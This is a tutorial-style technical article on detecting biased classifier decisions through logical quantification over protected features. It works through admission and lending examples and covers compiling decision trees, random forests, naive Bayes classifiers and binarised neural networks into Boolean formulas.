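# Testing a Classifier's Decisions for Bias by Quantifying over Protected Features

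## What the test asks, and the terms it needs

A classifier takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as admit or reject. Many institutions now use machine learning to fit classifiers to past records, and the resulting decisions can depend on a person's sex or race even if nobody intended it. Sex and race are examples of protected features, which are features that ought not to affect the decision. One way to look for bias is to check whether a given decision would have been different if only the person's protected features had been different and everything else about them had stayed the same.

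The question has an exact answer when a classifier's inputs take finitely many values. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, defined what it means for a decision, and for a whole classifier, to be biased in this sense. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, showed how universal quantification, an old operation in logic, yields a single formula for all the biased decisions. Both papers use a little logical notation.

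### Features, instances and formulas

A feature is one input variable of a classifier. In the simplest setting every feature is either true or false. The running example, which Darwiche and Marquis use, is a classifier that decides who enters an academic program on the basis of five features:

- E: the applicant passed the entrance exam
- F: the applicant is applying for the first time
- G: the applicant has good grades
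- W: the applicant has work experience
- R: the applicant comes from a rich hometown

An instance is a full assignment of values to all the features, so this classifier has 2⁵ = 32 possible instances. The classifier outputs 1 (a positive decision, here admission) or 0 (a negative decision, here rejection). A protected feature, here R, is one that the tester has declared should not affect the decision. Logic does not determine which features are protected. Darwiche and Hirth mention gender, zip code and ethnicity as candidates, and note that the classifier's designer may have treated a protected feature as an ordinary input.

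The capital letter names the feature, and the small letter states a value. For example, r means that the applicant comes from a rich hometown, and ¬r means that the applicant does not. A variable or its negation is called a literal, so r and ¬r are both literals. An instance is a list of five literals, such as (e, ¬f, g, w, r). The signs ∧ and ∨ stand for "and" and "or", where "or" includes the case in which both sides are true. Literals joined by "or" make a clause, which is true if at least one of them is true. Literals joined by "and" make a term, which is true only if all of them are true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses, and a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms. The same condition can usually be written in both forms. For example, (e ∨ r) ∧ (f ∨ r) is in CNF and r ∨ (e ∧ f) is in DNF, and they are true of exactly the same applicants.

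Δ is the formula that is true of exactly the instances the classifier decides positively. Its negation ¬Δ is true of exactly those it decides negatively. For the admission classifier Darwiche and Marquis give both in CNF:

Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

¬Δ = (¬e ∨ f ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬w)

Δ describes only which applicants the classifier admits, not how it decides. A decision tree and a neural network that admit the same applicants therefore have logically equivalent formulas.

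### Fixing a variable and quantifying it

To fix a variable to true in a formula is to replace every occurrence of it with "true" and simplify; fixing it to false works the same way. The notation is Δ|r for R fixed to true and Δ|¬r for R fixed to false, and logicians call the operation conditioning. In the admission formula R occurs in two clauses, (e ∨ r) and (f ∨ r). Fixing R to true makes both of them true, so they drop out:

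Δ|r = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

Fixing R to false shrinks the same two clauses to e and f. Once e and f must hold, (e ∨ g) and (e ∨ w) are redundant and the last clause reduces to g ∨ w:

Δ|¬r = e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w)

An applicant from elsewhere therefore has to pass the exam, be applying for the first time, and have either good grades or work experience. An applicant from a rich hometown has more ways to get in. For instance, good grades and work experience are enough even if the applicant fails the exam.

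Quantifying a variable combines the two fixed versions into one formula that no longer contains the variable. Universal quantification joins them with "and", existential quantification with "or":

∀X·Δ = (Δ|x) ∧ (Δ|¬x)

∃X·Δ = (Δ|x) ∨ (Δ|¬x)

The formula ∀X·Δ is true of an instance when Δ holds whatever value X takes, and ∃X·Δ is true of it when Δ holds for at least one value of X. For example, the toy rule e ∨ r admits anyone who passed the exam (e) or comes from a rich hometown (r). This rule is true when R is true and reduces to e when R is false, so ∀R·(e ∨ r) = e. In other words, the people who get in regardless of hometown are those who passed the exam. A stricter rule, e ∧ r, admits only people who satisfy both conditions. It reduces to e when R is true and is false when R is false, so ∃R·(e ∧ r) = e. The people who would get in from at least one kind of hometown are again those who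 passed. However, ∀R·(e ∧ r) is false, because the stricter rule admits nobody whose hometown isn't rich.

Each operation can be defined in terms of the other, since ∃X·Δ is the same as ¬(∀X·¬Δ). Multiple variables are quantified one at a time, and the order does not matter, as George Boole observed in 1854, when he used universal quantification for deduction and called it "elimination".

### Two applicants, worked by hand

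Two applicants have passed the exam, have good grades and work experience, and come from a rich hometown. One has applied before, (e, ¬f, g, w, r), and the other is applying for the first time, (e, f, g, w, r). Testing each decision means evaluating the five clauses for the applicant as described, then again with r changed to ¬r.

| Clause | Repeat applicant, r | Repeat applicant, ¬r | First-time applicant, r | First-time applicant, ¬r |
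|---|---|---|---|---|
| e ∨ g | true | true | true | true |
| e ∨ r | true | true | true | true |
| e ∨ w | true | true | true | true |
| f ∨ r | true | **false** | true | true |
| ¬f ∨ g ∨ w | true | true | true | true |
| Decision | admit | reject | admit | admit |

The repeat applicant is admitted only because of the hometown. The clause f ∨ r is true when the applicant is applying for the first time (f) or comes from a rich hometown (r), and without r the repeat applicant meets neither condition. The first-time applicant satisfies the clause through f and would be admitted even without r.

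### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier's decision Δ(α) on an instance α biased if and only if Δ(α) ≠ Δ(β) for some instance β that differs from α only in protected features. The repeat applicant's admission is biased, and the first-time applicant's is not. "Biased" is a technical term here, not a legal verdict, and it applies to both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If changing the protected features turns an admission into a rejection, reversing the change turns the rejection back into an admission, so biased decisions come in opposed pairs. For example, the admission of (e, ¬f, g, w, r) and the rejection of (e, ¬f, g, w, ¬r) are both biased.

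Where there are several protected features, the definition allows any number of them to change together, and this matters. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants who have a good grade average (G) and who also passed the exam (E), are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R):

Δ₃ = (g ∧ e) ∨ (g ∧ m) ∨ (g ∧ r)

The protected features are M (being a man) and R (coming from a rich hometown). Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. If only his sex or only his hometown is changed, the other feature still gets him admitted. If both are changed, the classifier rejects him, so his admission is biased. A tester who changed one protected feature at a time would miss this. *FairQuant* (2024), a work on certifying neural networks, defines fairness one attribute at a time, so by its definition Bob's admission is fair with respect to both sex and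 hometown, each taken separately.

Darwiche and Hirth define a classifier as biased if and only if at least one of its decisions is biased. This threshold is deliberately low, so a biased classifier can still make many unbiased decisions. For example, Lisa is a woman from a rich hometown who has good grades and passed the exam. Δ₃ admits her and would admit anyone with the same grades and exam result, so its decision on her is unbiased. But Δ₃ is still biased, because it admits Heather and rejects Nancy, two women with good grades who failed the exam and who differ only in that Heather's hometown is rich.

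The running example's formula shows why, since R occurs in only two of its five clauses. An applicant with both e and f satisfies those two clauses regardless of hometown, so hometown doesn't affect the decision. An applicant who fails one of the other three clauses, for example by having neither passed the exam nor earned good grades, is rejected regardless of hometown. R therefore decides the outcome only for applicants who satisfy the other three clauses but lack e or f.

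The definition also covers every possible instance, whether or not such a person has ever applied. A college could therefore use a biased classifier for years without making a biased decision about any of its actual applicants. One pair of instances is enough to prove bias, but proving its absence requires covering the whole space of instances, and the quantified formulas are useful for this.

### The requirement on the whole classifier

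The requirement that a classifier make no biased decisions is known as fairness through unawareness. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, restate it as follows: for all instances x and y, if x and y agree on every unprotected feature, the classifier gives them the same output. Two such instances can differ only in protected features, so the requirement fails exactly when some decision is biased. Other papers use different terms. *FairQuant* uses "individual fairness" for both the property of one input and that of the whole input domain. In the terms of *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a classifier is unbiased if and only if all its protected features are "globally redundant".

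At this level, it makes no difference whether features are flipped one at a time or together. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* that if two instances differ in several protected features and get different decisions, changing those features one at a time must switch the decision at some step. For example, changing Bob's sex gives Heather, whom Δ₃ admits, and then changing her hometown gives Nancy, whom it rejects. Heather and Nancy differ only in hometown, so they reveal bias in the classifier, even though no single change to Bob's features reveals bias in the decision on him.

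Statistical measures of fairness compare groups instead. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) lists three main criteria: independence (the groups receive positive decisions at the same rate), separation (the groups receive positive decisions at the same rate among people with the same true outcome) and sufficiency (among people who received the same decision, the true outcomes are distributed alike in each group). All three describe a population, so a change in who applies can alter the result even if the classifier stays the same. Whether a decision is biased, however, depends on the classifier and the one instance. The two approaches can disagree in either direction. Suppose a college admits exactly those who pass its exam, and 80 percent of applicants from rich hometowns pass, compared with 40 percent of the rest.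 The admission rates differ by a factor of two, but no decision is biased. Now suppose the college admits rich-hometown applicants who pass and other applicants who fail, and half of each group passes. The admission rates are equal, but every decision is biased.

Ignatiev and colleagues argue for the unawareness criterion, at least for testing training data. They call a dataset biased if it contains two examples that agree on the unprotected features, differ on the protected ones and belong to different classes. They then prove that this is the only non-trivial criterion that meets four conditions. Recoding the features must not change the result. A dataset in which everyone has the same protected characteristics must not count as biased. Discarding an unprotected feature must not make a dataset less biased. Two examples must always be enough to prove bias. Much of the result depends on the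 last condition, which rules out any measure that needs rates across a population. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that this condition is restrictive and that other notions of fairness become possible without it, so the theorem will not persuade someone who thinks fairness is about group rates.

### Unaware does not mean uninformed

The word "unawareness" suggests a classifier that never received the protected feature, and some definitions use it that way. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) applies the term to any predictor that does not explicitly use protected attributes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) uses a stricter definition that also excludes them from the data and training. Ignatiev and colleagues start from the "not explicitly used" wording, observe that it encourages checking the classifier's text, and replace it with the condition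 on outputs.

Requiring that a classifier's output stay the same when R changes is weaker than requiring that the classifier never receive R. A classifier that never receives R meets both conditions, though it may still rely on proxies, which are unprotected features that carry information about R. A classifier that does receive R can still meet the condition on outputs. For example, the formula (r ∧ e) ∨ (¬r ∧ e) contains R but is equivalent to e, so a check of its inputs would flag it even though changing R never changes its output.

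Ignatiev and colleagues give a small example of this in learned models. Each of the five rows in their table records whether a student enjoyed a hike, along with five features: whether it was sunny, whether it was windy, whether there were classes, whether there were exams, and the student's gender. Two standard software packages each learned a decision tree that tests only gender and fits all five rows. A tree that predicts enjoyment when it is sunny and there are no classes also fits all five rows. This second tree satisfies the requirement, even though the table includes gender.

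Deleting the gender column would have ruled out the one-question tree from the start and would have had no downside for this table. In other data, two people may differ only in the protected feature and have different recorded outcomes. Removing that feature then leaves two identical descriptions with contradictory labels, which is one reason Ignatiev and colleagues give for sometimes keeping protected features.

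## Writing a trained classifier as a logical formula

Darwiche and Marquis supplied the formula Δ along with their admission classifier. A model learned from data comes as a list of weights, a table of probabilities or a collection of decision trees, so a tester has to convert it to a formula before quantifying over its features. The conversion is possible because many numerical models just sort a finite set of instances into classes, as Darwiche observed in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020).

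The crudest method is to run the model on every possible instance and join the admitted ones with "or". This takes 32 runs for five binary features, but more than a billion for 30. Practical methods avoid listing every instance by building the formula from the model's structure.

### A points score

Suppose a college gives applicants 2 points for good grades (G), 2 for passing the entrance exam (E) and 1 for coming from a rich hometown (R). It admits anyone with at least 3 points.

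| The applicant has | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 | reject |
| r only | 1 | reject |
| e only | 2 | reject |
| g only | 2 | reject |
| e and r | 3 | admit |
| g and r | 3 | admit |
| g and e | 4 | admit |
| all three | 5 | admit |

The college admits exactly the applicants who have at least two of the three characteristics:

Δ = (g ∧ e) ∨ (g ∧ r) ∨ (e ∧ r)

In CNF the same condition is (g ∨ e) ∧ (g ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ r). The formula contains no weights, and swapping g and r leaves it unchanged. The hometown therefore matters as much as the grades or the exam, even though it earns half as many points. A college that gave 1 point for each and required 2 would admit the same people.

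The formula also depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, it is g ∧ e, and with a pass mark of 2, it is g ∨ e. In both cases the hometown still adds its point but never changes a decision. A tester who looked only at the weights could not tell these colleges apart.

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. Each path through the tree is a term, since it applies only to people who match every test result along it. Joining the paths that end in admission with "or" gives Δ in DNF, as Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) describes how to get CNF from the paths that end in rejection. An applicant is admitted exactly when they follow none of these paths, so negating each one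 and joining the results with "and" gives Δ in CNF.

Trees can handle numeric features without loss. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, gives a tree that outputs yes or no based on a person's age and body mass index (BMI). It compares age only with 18 and 40, and BMI only with 25, 27 and 30. Two people in the same age range and the same BMI range always get the same output, so the infinitely many possible inputs reduce to 3 × 4 = 12 cases. The output is yes for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, people 18 or older but under 40 with a BMI of at least 27, and people 40 or older with a BMI of at least 25.

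A random forest is a collection of trees that classifies each instance by majority vote. With three trees, Δ is the "at least two of the three" formula again, with the trees' formulas in place of g, e and r. Writing out every possible majority soon becomes infeasible, since 100 trees contain about 10²⁹ different groups of 51.

One solution is to add a helper variable for each tree's vote, plus more helpers to count the votes, and give the resulting CNF to a SAT solver (a program that searches for an assignment that makes a formula true). But Ji and Darwiche (2026) point out in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that such a CNF is not equivalent to Δ. It can be false for an instance that the forest accepts if the helpers have the wrong values. A tester therefore cannot quantify features out of it as if it were Δ.

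Their own method avoids helper variables by using a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators. A comparator takes two formulas α and β and returns α ∨ β followed by α ∧ β, so if only one of the two is true, the first output is true and the second is false. After enough comparators, all the yes votes are at the front, and output k is true exactly when at least k trees vote yes. For 100 trees, output 51 is the formula for a strict majority.

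When the number of trees is even, their votes can tie. Ji and Darwiche let a tied instance belong to both classes, and fewer than 1 percent of the instances they tested were tied. In a bias test, Δ and ¬Δ must not overlap, so the tester has to use the same tie-breaking rule as the model in use.

The sorting network produces a circuit, which is a formula that stores each repeated part only once. Ji and Darwiche built circuits for forests of 15 to 100 trees, each at most four questions deep, on 19 public datasets. No forest took longer than 7.11 seconds. With 1,000 trees, the slowest took 324 seconds and produced a circuit with 3.8 million nodes.

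A compact circuit can still be hard to use, because checking whether any instance makes it true may take a long search. Ji and Darwiche therefore also build decision graphs, from which they can compute the reasons for a decision in time proportional to the graphs' size. On most datasets, the graphs take far more computing resources to build than the circuits. The figures below are averages per class.

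| Dataset | Features | Trees | Circuit: nodes | Circuit: seconds | Decision graphs: nodes | Decision graphs: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 9 | 100 | 2,318 | 0.1 | 43 | 1.7 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 0.1 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 0.7 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 0.1 | 341,053 | 156 |

The number of trees predicts the difficulty poorly. The 100 trees for xd6 reduce to 43 nodes, while nine trees for waveform-21 need 341,053. Ji and Darwiche handled at least 50 trees on 12 of the 19 datasets. As of 2026, exact conversion into a convenient form works for forests of shallow trees on a few dozen features at most, and sometimes takes most of an hour per class.

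### Bayesian classifiers and ordered binary decision diagrams

Classifiers that calculate probabilities have no paths to read off. The usual target for them is an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD). An OBDD asks about one feature at a time, as a tree does, but every path asks its questions in the same order, and paths can rejoin once the difference between them no longer matters. An OBDD for the points score has four nodes:

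| Node | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good grades? | go to 2 | go to 3 |
| 2 | Passed the exam? | admit | go to 4 |
| 3 | Passed the exam? | go to 4 | reject |
| 4 | Rich hometown? | admit | reject |

An applicant with good grades who failed the exam has 2 points, and so does an applicant with poor grades who passed it. Both need exactly one more point, so their paths meet at node 4. A decision tree would need two copies of that node.

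A naive Bayes classifier starts from a prior probability, updates it for each feature as if the features were independent within each class, and compares the result with a threshold. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial uses one that predicts pregnancy from a urine test (U), a blood test (B) and a scan (S), with a prior of 0.87 and a threshold of 0.90. A positive urine test and a negative blood test bring the probability to 0.948, and the reverse results bring it to 0.924. In both cases only the scan remains, and the classifier answers yes if it is positive and no if it is negative. The compiler works through the features one at a time, detects that the two cases are equivalent and sends both to the same node.

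The resulting formula is s ∨ (b ∧ u). The decision is yes if the scan is positive or if the blood and urine tests are both positive. Any prior from 0.684 to 0.970 gives the same decisions, so two models with quite different parameters can have the same formula and get the same result in a bias test.

Later compilers also handle Bayesian networks whose features depend on one another. Darwiche and Hirth used such a compiler to turn a college admission network into an OBDD with the formula e ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w), which makes the same decision as the network on every instance.

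In *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations*, Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly the output grows. They compiled four to ten artificial naive Bayes classifiers of each size into OBDDs, then negated every path that ends in a negative decision to obtain a CNF. The table gives their averages.

| Features | OBDD nodes | CNF clauses | Time to write the CNF |
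|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 1.4 milliseconds |
| 10 | 42 | 64 | 32 milliseconds |
| 16 | 370 | 2,598 | 2.7 seconds |
| 20 | 1,020 | 27,122 | 4 minutes |
| 22 | 2,546 | 123,878 | 7 minutes |
| 25 | 8,626 | 684,847 | 91 hours |

At 25 features the OBDD has only 8,626 nodes for 33.5 million possible instances. The CNF grows much faster because it needs a clause for every rejecting path, and the number of paths multiplies wherever they rejoin and split again. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the encoding time as linear in the size of the OBDD, but from 22 to 25 features their average node count grows by a factor of 3.4 and their average time by a factor of about 760. With this many features, a tester would do better to work on the OBDD directly.

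A Decision-DNNF circuit is similar to an OBDD but more flexible. Each "or" in it branches on one variable, as in (x ∧ α) ∨ (¬x ∧ β), and different branches can test variables in different orders. The parts of each "and" share no variables, so the circuit can split a problem into independent parts. Every OBDD is also a Decision-DNNF, but for some classifiers the smallest OBDD is far larger than the smallest Decision-DNNF.

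### Binarised neural networks

A neural network consists of neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the result through an activation function. If the inputs are all 0 or 1 and the activation is a simple threshold, each neuron is a points score. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

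Its formula is (¬c ∧ (a ∨ b)) ∨ (c ∧ a ∧ b), which is true when at least two of a, b and ¬c are true. Shi and colleagues compile each neuron into an OBDD, connect the OBDDs in the same way as the neurons, and compile the whole circuit into a sentential decision diagram, another representation related to the OBDD.

Compiling even one neuron is NP-hard, so no method can be fast in every case unless P = NP. For real-valued weights, the known bound on the OBDD's size grows like 2^(n/2) for n inputs, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. For whole-number weights, the bound grows like n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of the weights and the threshold. With 100 inputs, weights of at most 10 and a threshold of 100, the bound is at most 110,000. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply real weights by a constant and truncate the results to whole numbers. This let them compile networks with hundreds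 of features, where earlier work had managed dozens.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) went further in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* by restricting the weights to +1 and −1. They encoded networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters as CNFs in under a minute each. These CNFs grow only in proportion to the network's size, but they contain helper variables, so they are not Δ itself. Ordinary networks with real-valued signals between neurons need other methods.

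### Categories and the negative formula

A Boolean variable has only two values, so it cannot directly represent a feature with more, such as ethnicity. The common fix is to use one yes-or-no variable per value. Four ethnic groups then need four variables, which have 16 combinations, and the tester must add a constraint to exclude the 12 that put a person in several groups or in none. Darwiche prefers to extend the logic so that a literal can state a set of values, such as "group 1 or group 3". This avoids the impossible combinations, but software written for Boolean formulas does not apply directly. The choice matters most when numeric features are cut into ranges, because this can create many values per feature. Darwiche reports forests whose features end up with thousands.

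Rejections can be biased too, so the test also needs ¬Δ in a form that allows fast quantification. This is easy for some representations. Swapping "admit" and "reject" at the ends of a decision tree or an OBDD gives ¬Δ without increasing its size, and *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that a random forest can be negated in linear time.

CNF formulas are harder to negate. The negation is a DNF of the same size, but converting it back to CNF can make it exponentially larger. For example, (¬a₁ ∨ ¬b₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬a₂₀ ∨ ¬b₂₀) has 20 clauses, while its negation needs 2²⁰ clauses in CNF, more than a million. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares the standard representations on this and other operations. OBDDs allow fast negation, but CNF and DNF do not. The paper leaves open whether d-DNNF, the wider family that includes Decision-DNNF,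 allows it. A tester who wants both formulas in one of the harder forms may have to compile the model twice, once for each decision.

### Exact and approximate formulas

The formula is exact for decision trees and forests if numeric features are divided into intervals at the model's own thresholds. It is also exact for Bayesian classifiers with discrete features, and for threshold networks with binary inputs and unrounded weights. In other cases, it may give a different output from the model on some instances, so the test can wrongly report a decision as biased or unbiased.

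Grouping numbers into ranges is one source of error. Suppose a lender adds 5 points for a rich hometown to an applicant's income in thousands and approves anyone who reaches 40. Hometown decides the outcome for incomes from 35 up to 40. A tester who treats everyone between 30 and 50 as earning 40 would conclude that they are all approved regardless of hometown. The test would miss an applicant earning 37, who gets the loan only with a rich hometown. A range from 30 to 42, with a midpoint of 36, causes the opposite error. The formula marks everyone in that range as dependent on hometown, including an applicant earning 41 who would get the loan anyway.

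Cutting at exactly 35 and 40 removes both errors. But if the lender also adds savings to the score, the income at which the hometown matters changes with every amount saved, so no finite set of ranges is exact.

Rounding weights can cause the same problem. If a tester drops the decimals from Shi and colleagues' neuron, the weights become 1, 0 and −1 and the threshold becomes 0. Input B then has no effect, so if B is the protected feature, the formula passes the test even though the real neuron fails it, because B alone decides the neuron's output when A and C are both 0. Multiplying by 10 before dropping the decimals gives weights of 11, 9 and −10 and a threshold of 5, which reproduce every decision of the original neuron.

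A tester can also train a simpler model to imitate the original and convert that instead. *ASTERYX* (2022) uses a random forest in this way. The formula represents the forest exactly, but any conclusion about bias applies to the original only where the two models agree.

Missing a bias is a more serious error than falsely indicating one, because it is harder to detect. When an approximate formula indicates a biased decision, the tester can run the original model on the two instances and see whether its decisions differ. When the formula indicates no bias, the tester has no pair to check, and the original model may still be biased on instances that the formula gets wrong.

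## Quantifying out the protected features

With Δ written down, a tester can find every biased decision by quantification. An instance consists of its protected values and its profile, the list of all its other values. When hometown is the protected feature, the applicants (e, ¬f, g, w, r) and (e, ¬f, g, w, ¬r) have the same profile, (e, ¬f, g, w). A decision is biased exactly when the classifier decides differently on another instance with the same profile. So if the classifier accepts some instances with a given profile and rejects others, all of those decisions are biased, and otherwise none are.

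### The four formulas

Let X stand for all the protected features together. Darwiche and Marquis prove that each kind of decision has its own formula:

| Kind of decision | Formula |
|---|---|
| unbiased positive | ∀X·Δ |
| unbiased negative | ∀X·¬Δ |
| biased positive | Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·Δ) |
| biased negative | ¬Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·¬Δ) |

The proof needs only the definitions:

1. Quantifying one binary feature joins two fixed versions of a formula with "and". After n features, ∀X·Δ is the "and" of 2ⁿ versions of Δ, one for each way of fixing the protected features.
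2. Each version is true of an instance α exactly when the classifier accepts the instance that has α's profile and those fixed values.
3. So ∀X·Δ is true of α exactly when the classifier accepts every instance with α's profile. One of these is α itself, which means that the decision on α is positive. The rest are all the instances that differ from α only in protected features, which means that the decision is unbiased.
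4. Conversely, if the decision on α is positive and unbiased, the classifier accepts α and everything that differs from it only in protected features. All 2ⁿ versions are then true of α, and so is ∀X·Δ.
5. The same argument with ¬Δ in place of Δ covers the unbiased negatives.
6. A biased positive decision is a positive decision that ∀X·Δ leaves out, hence Δ ∧ ¬(∀X·Δ). The biased negatives follow in the same way.

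A classifier is unbiased if and only if ∀X·Δ is equivalent to Δ. The tester doesn't have to check ¬Δ as well, because biased decisions come in pairs, one positive and one negative, so a classifier with no biased positive decisions has no biased negative ones either.

A single formula covers all the biased decisions together. Since ¬(∀X·Δ) is the same as ∃X·¬Δ, and ¬(∀X·¬Δ) is the same as ∃X·Δ, the two biased formulas become:

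Δ ∧ (∃X·¬Δ)

¬Δ ∧ (∃X·Δ)

Any instance that satisfies Δ also satisfies ∃X·Δ, so adding ∃X·Δ to the first line changes nothing. Adding ∃X·¬Δ to the second changes nothing either. Both lines now contain the same pair of conditions, one together with Δ and the other together with ¬Δ. Every instance satisfies either Δ or ¬Δ, so joining the lines with "or" leaves just the pair:

(∃X·Δ) ∧ (∃X·¬Δ)

This formula contains no protected feature. It is true of a profile when the classifier accepts at least one instance with that profile and rejects another.

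### The admission classifier with hometown protected

To quantify R out of the admission formula, the tester deletes r and ¬r from every clause:

Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ (e ∨ r) ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ (f ∨ r) ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w)

∀R·Δ = (e ∨ g) ∧ e ∧ (e ∨ w) ∧ f ∧ (¬f ∨ g ∨ w) = e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w)

The classifier admits these applicants regardless of hometown. The formula is the same as Δ|¬r, the rule for applicants from elsewhere, because a rich hometown can only help under this classifier. Deleting the same literals from ¬Δ gives the applicants it rejects regardless of hometown:

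∀R·¬Δ = (¬e ∨ f) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬g) ∧ (¬e ∨ ¬f ∨ ¬w) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬w)

This simplifies to (¬e ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬w)) ∨ (f ∧ ¬g ∧ ¬w). These applicants either failed the exam and lack good grades or work experience, or are applying for the first time and lack both.

The biased positives satisfy Δ but not e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w). None of them can have ¬r, because for applicants with ¬r the two formulas agree. That leaves applicants with r, and there are two cases. Someone who passed the exam must be a repeat applicant: a first-time applicant who passed gets in regardless of hometown with good grades or work experience, and doesn't get in at all without either. Someone who failed the exam gets in only with both good grades and work experience, and then only because of the hometown. The biased positives are therefore

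r ∧ ((e ∧ ¬f) ∨ (¬e ∧ g ∧ w))

and the biased negatives have the same profiles with ¬r in place of r. The table shows the outcome for each profile.

| | g, w | g, ¬w | ¬g, w | ¬g, ¬w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, f | admit | admit | admit | reject |
| e, ¬f | depends on R | depends on R | depends on R | depends on R |
| ¬e, f | depends on R | reject | reject | reject |
| ¬e, ¬f | depends on R | reject | reject | reject |

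Because the answer is a formula, the tester can ask further questions by adding conditions to it. Darwiche and Marquis ask whether any applicant who got in because of a rich hometown could have failed the exam. Adding ¬e to the formula for biased positives gives

¬e ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r

So such applicants are possible, but they must have good grades and work experience. Adding f instead gives ¬e ∧ f ∧ g ∧ w ∧ r, so a first-time applicant whose admission depends on hometown must have failed the exam.

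¬(∀X·Δ) differs from ∀X·¬Δ, though the two are easy to confuse. In this example, ¬(∀R·Δ) is true of everyone the classifier would reject for at least one value of R (hometown), including the repeat applicant (e, ¬f, g, w, r), whom it admits. ∀R·¬Δ is true only of people it would reject regardless of hometown.

The gap between the two can be very large. Darwiche and Marquis also describe a lender that considers whether an applicant has defaulted on an earlier loan (D), has a guarantor (G), owns a home (H) and has a high income (I):

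Δ = (h ∨ i) ∧ (¬d ∨ g) ∧ (¬d ∨ i)

¬Δ = (d ∨ ¬i) ∧ (d ∨ ¬h) ∧ (¬g ∨ ¬i)

Universally quantifying D and G out of Δ removes both literals from the clause ¬d ∨ g. The empty clause that remains is false, so ∀D,G·Δ is false for everyone. But ∀D,G·¬Δ is ¬h ∧ ¬i, which is true only of people with neither a home nor a high income. Every approval therefore depends on default history and guarantor taken together, while some rejections do not. A tester who looked only at approvals would find that the classifier is biased with respect to D and G, but would miss that it rejects some people whatever their values for these two features.

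### Deleting literals from a CNF or a DNF

Deletion works on a CNF because universal quantification distributes over "and", so R can be quantified out of each clause separately. A clause r ∨ β, where β doesn't contain R, is true when R is true and reduces to β when R is false, and the "and" of these two results is β. A clause ¬r ∨ β also gives β, and a clause without R stays as it is. One pass through the CNF is enough for any number of protected features, so the time grows in proportion to the CNF's length.

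The rule works only if no clause contains both a variable and its negation. For example, r ∨ ¬r ∨ e is true of everyone, so it has no effect on Δ. Deleting r and ¬r would leave e, and the test would then report bias in admitting people who failed the exam, even if there was none. Darwiche and Marquis exclude such clauses by definition. A tester whose CNF comes from other software should remove them before applying the rule.

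Negative decisions also require a CNF of ¬Δ, which can take a lot of computation to obtain from a CNF of Δ. A decision tree gives a CNF of Δ from its rejecting paths and a CNF of ¬Δ from its admitting paths, so computing all four formulas takes linear time.

In a DNF, deleting the protected literals gives ∃X·Δ instead of ∀X·Δ. Existential quantification passes through "or", and a term r ∧ β becomes β when R is true and false when R is false, so the "or" of the two results is β. The admission classifier in DNF shows how much difference this makes:

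Δ = (e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ g ∧ r) ∨ (e ∧ w ∧ r) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f ∧ r) ∨ (g ∧ w ∧ r)

Deleting r from the last four terms and simplifying gives (e ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ w) ∨ (e ∧ ¬f) ∨ (g ∧ w). The people who satisfy this formula are those the classifier would admit with at least one kind of hometown. A tester who mistook the formula for ∀R·Δ would conclude that no admission is biased, since everyone the classifier admits satisfies the formula.

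The correct step here is to drop every term that mentions R. That leaves (e ∧ f ∧ g) ∨ (e ∧ f ∧ w), which equals e ∧ f ∧ (g ∨ w), as before. Dropping terms is safe here because the DNF lists all the prime implicants of Δ, the terms that guarantee a positive decision but would no longer do so if any literal were removed. It can fail with other DNFs. For example, (r ∧ e) ∨ (¬r ∧ e) is equivalent to e, but both terms mention R, so dropping them leaves nothing.

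An operation called consensus fixes this. Given two terms x ∧ α and ¬x ∧ β, it adds the term α ∧ β. In this example it adds e, and dropping the two original terms leaves the right answer. In a large DNF with many protected features, the added terms can make the formula exponentially larger.

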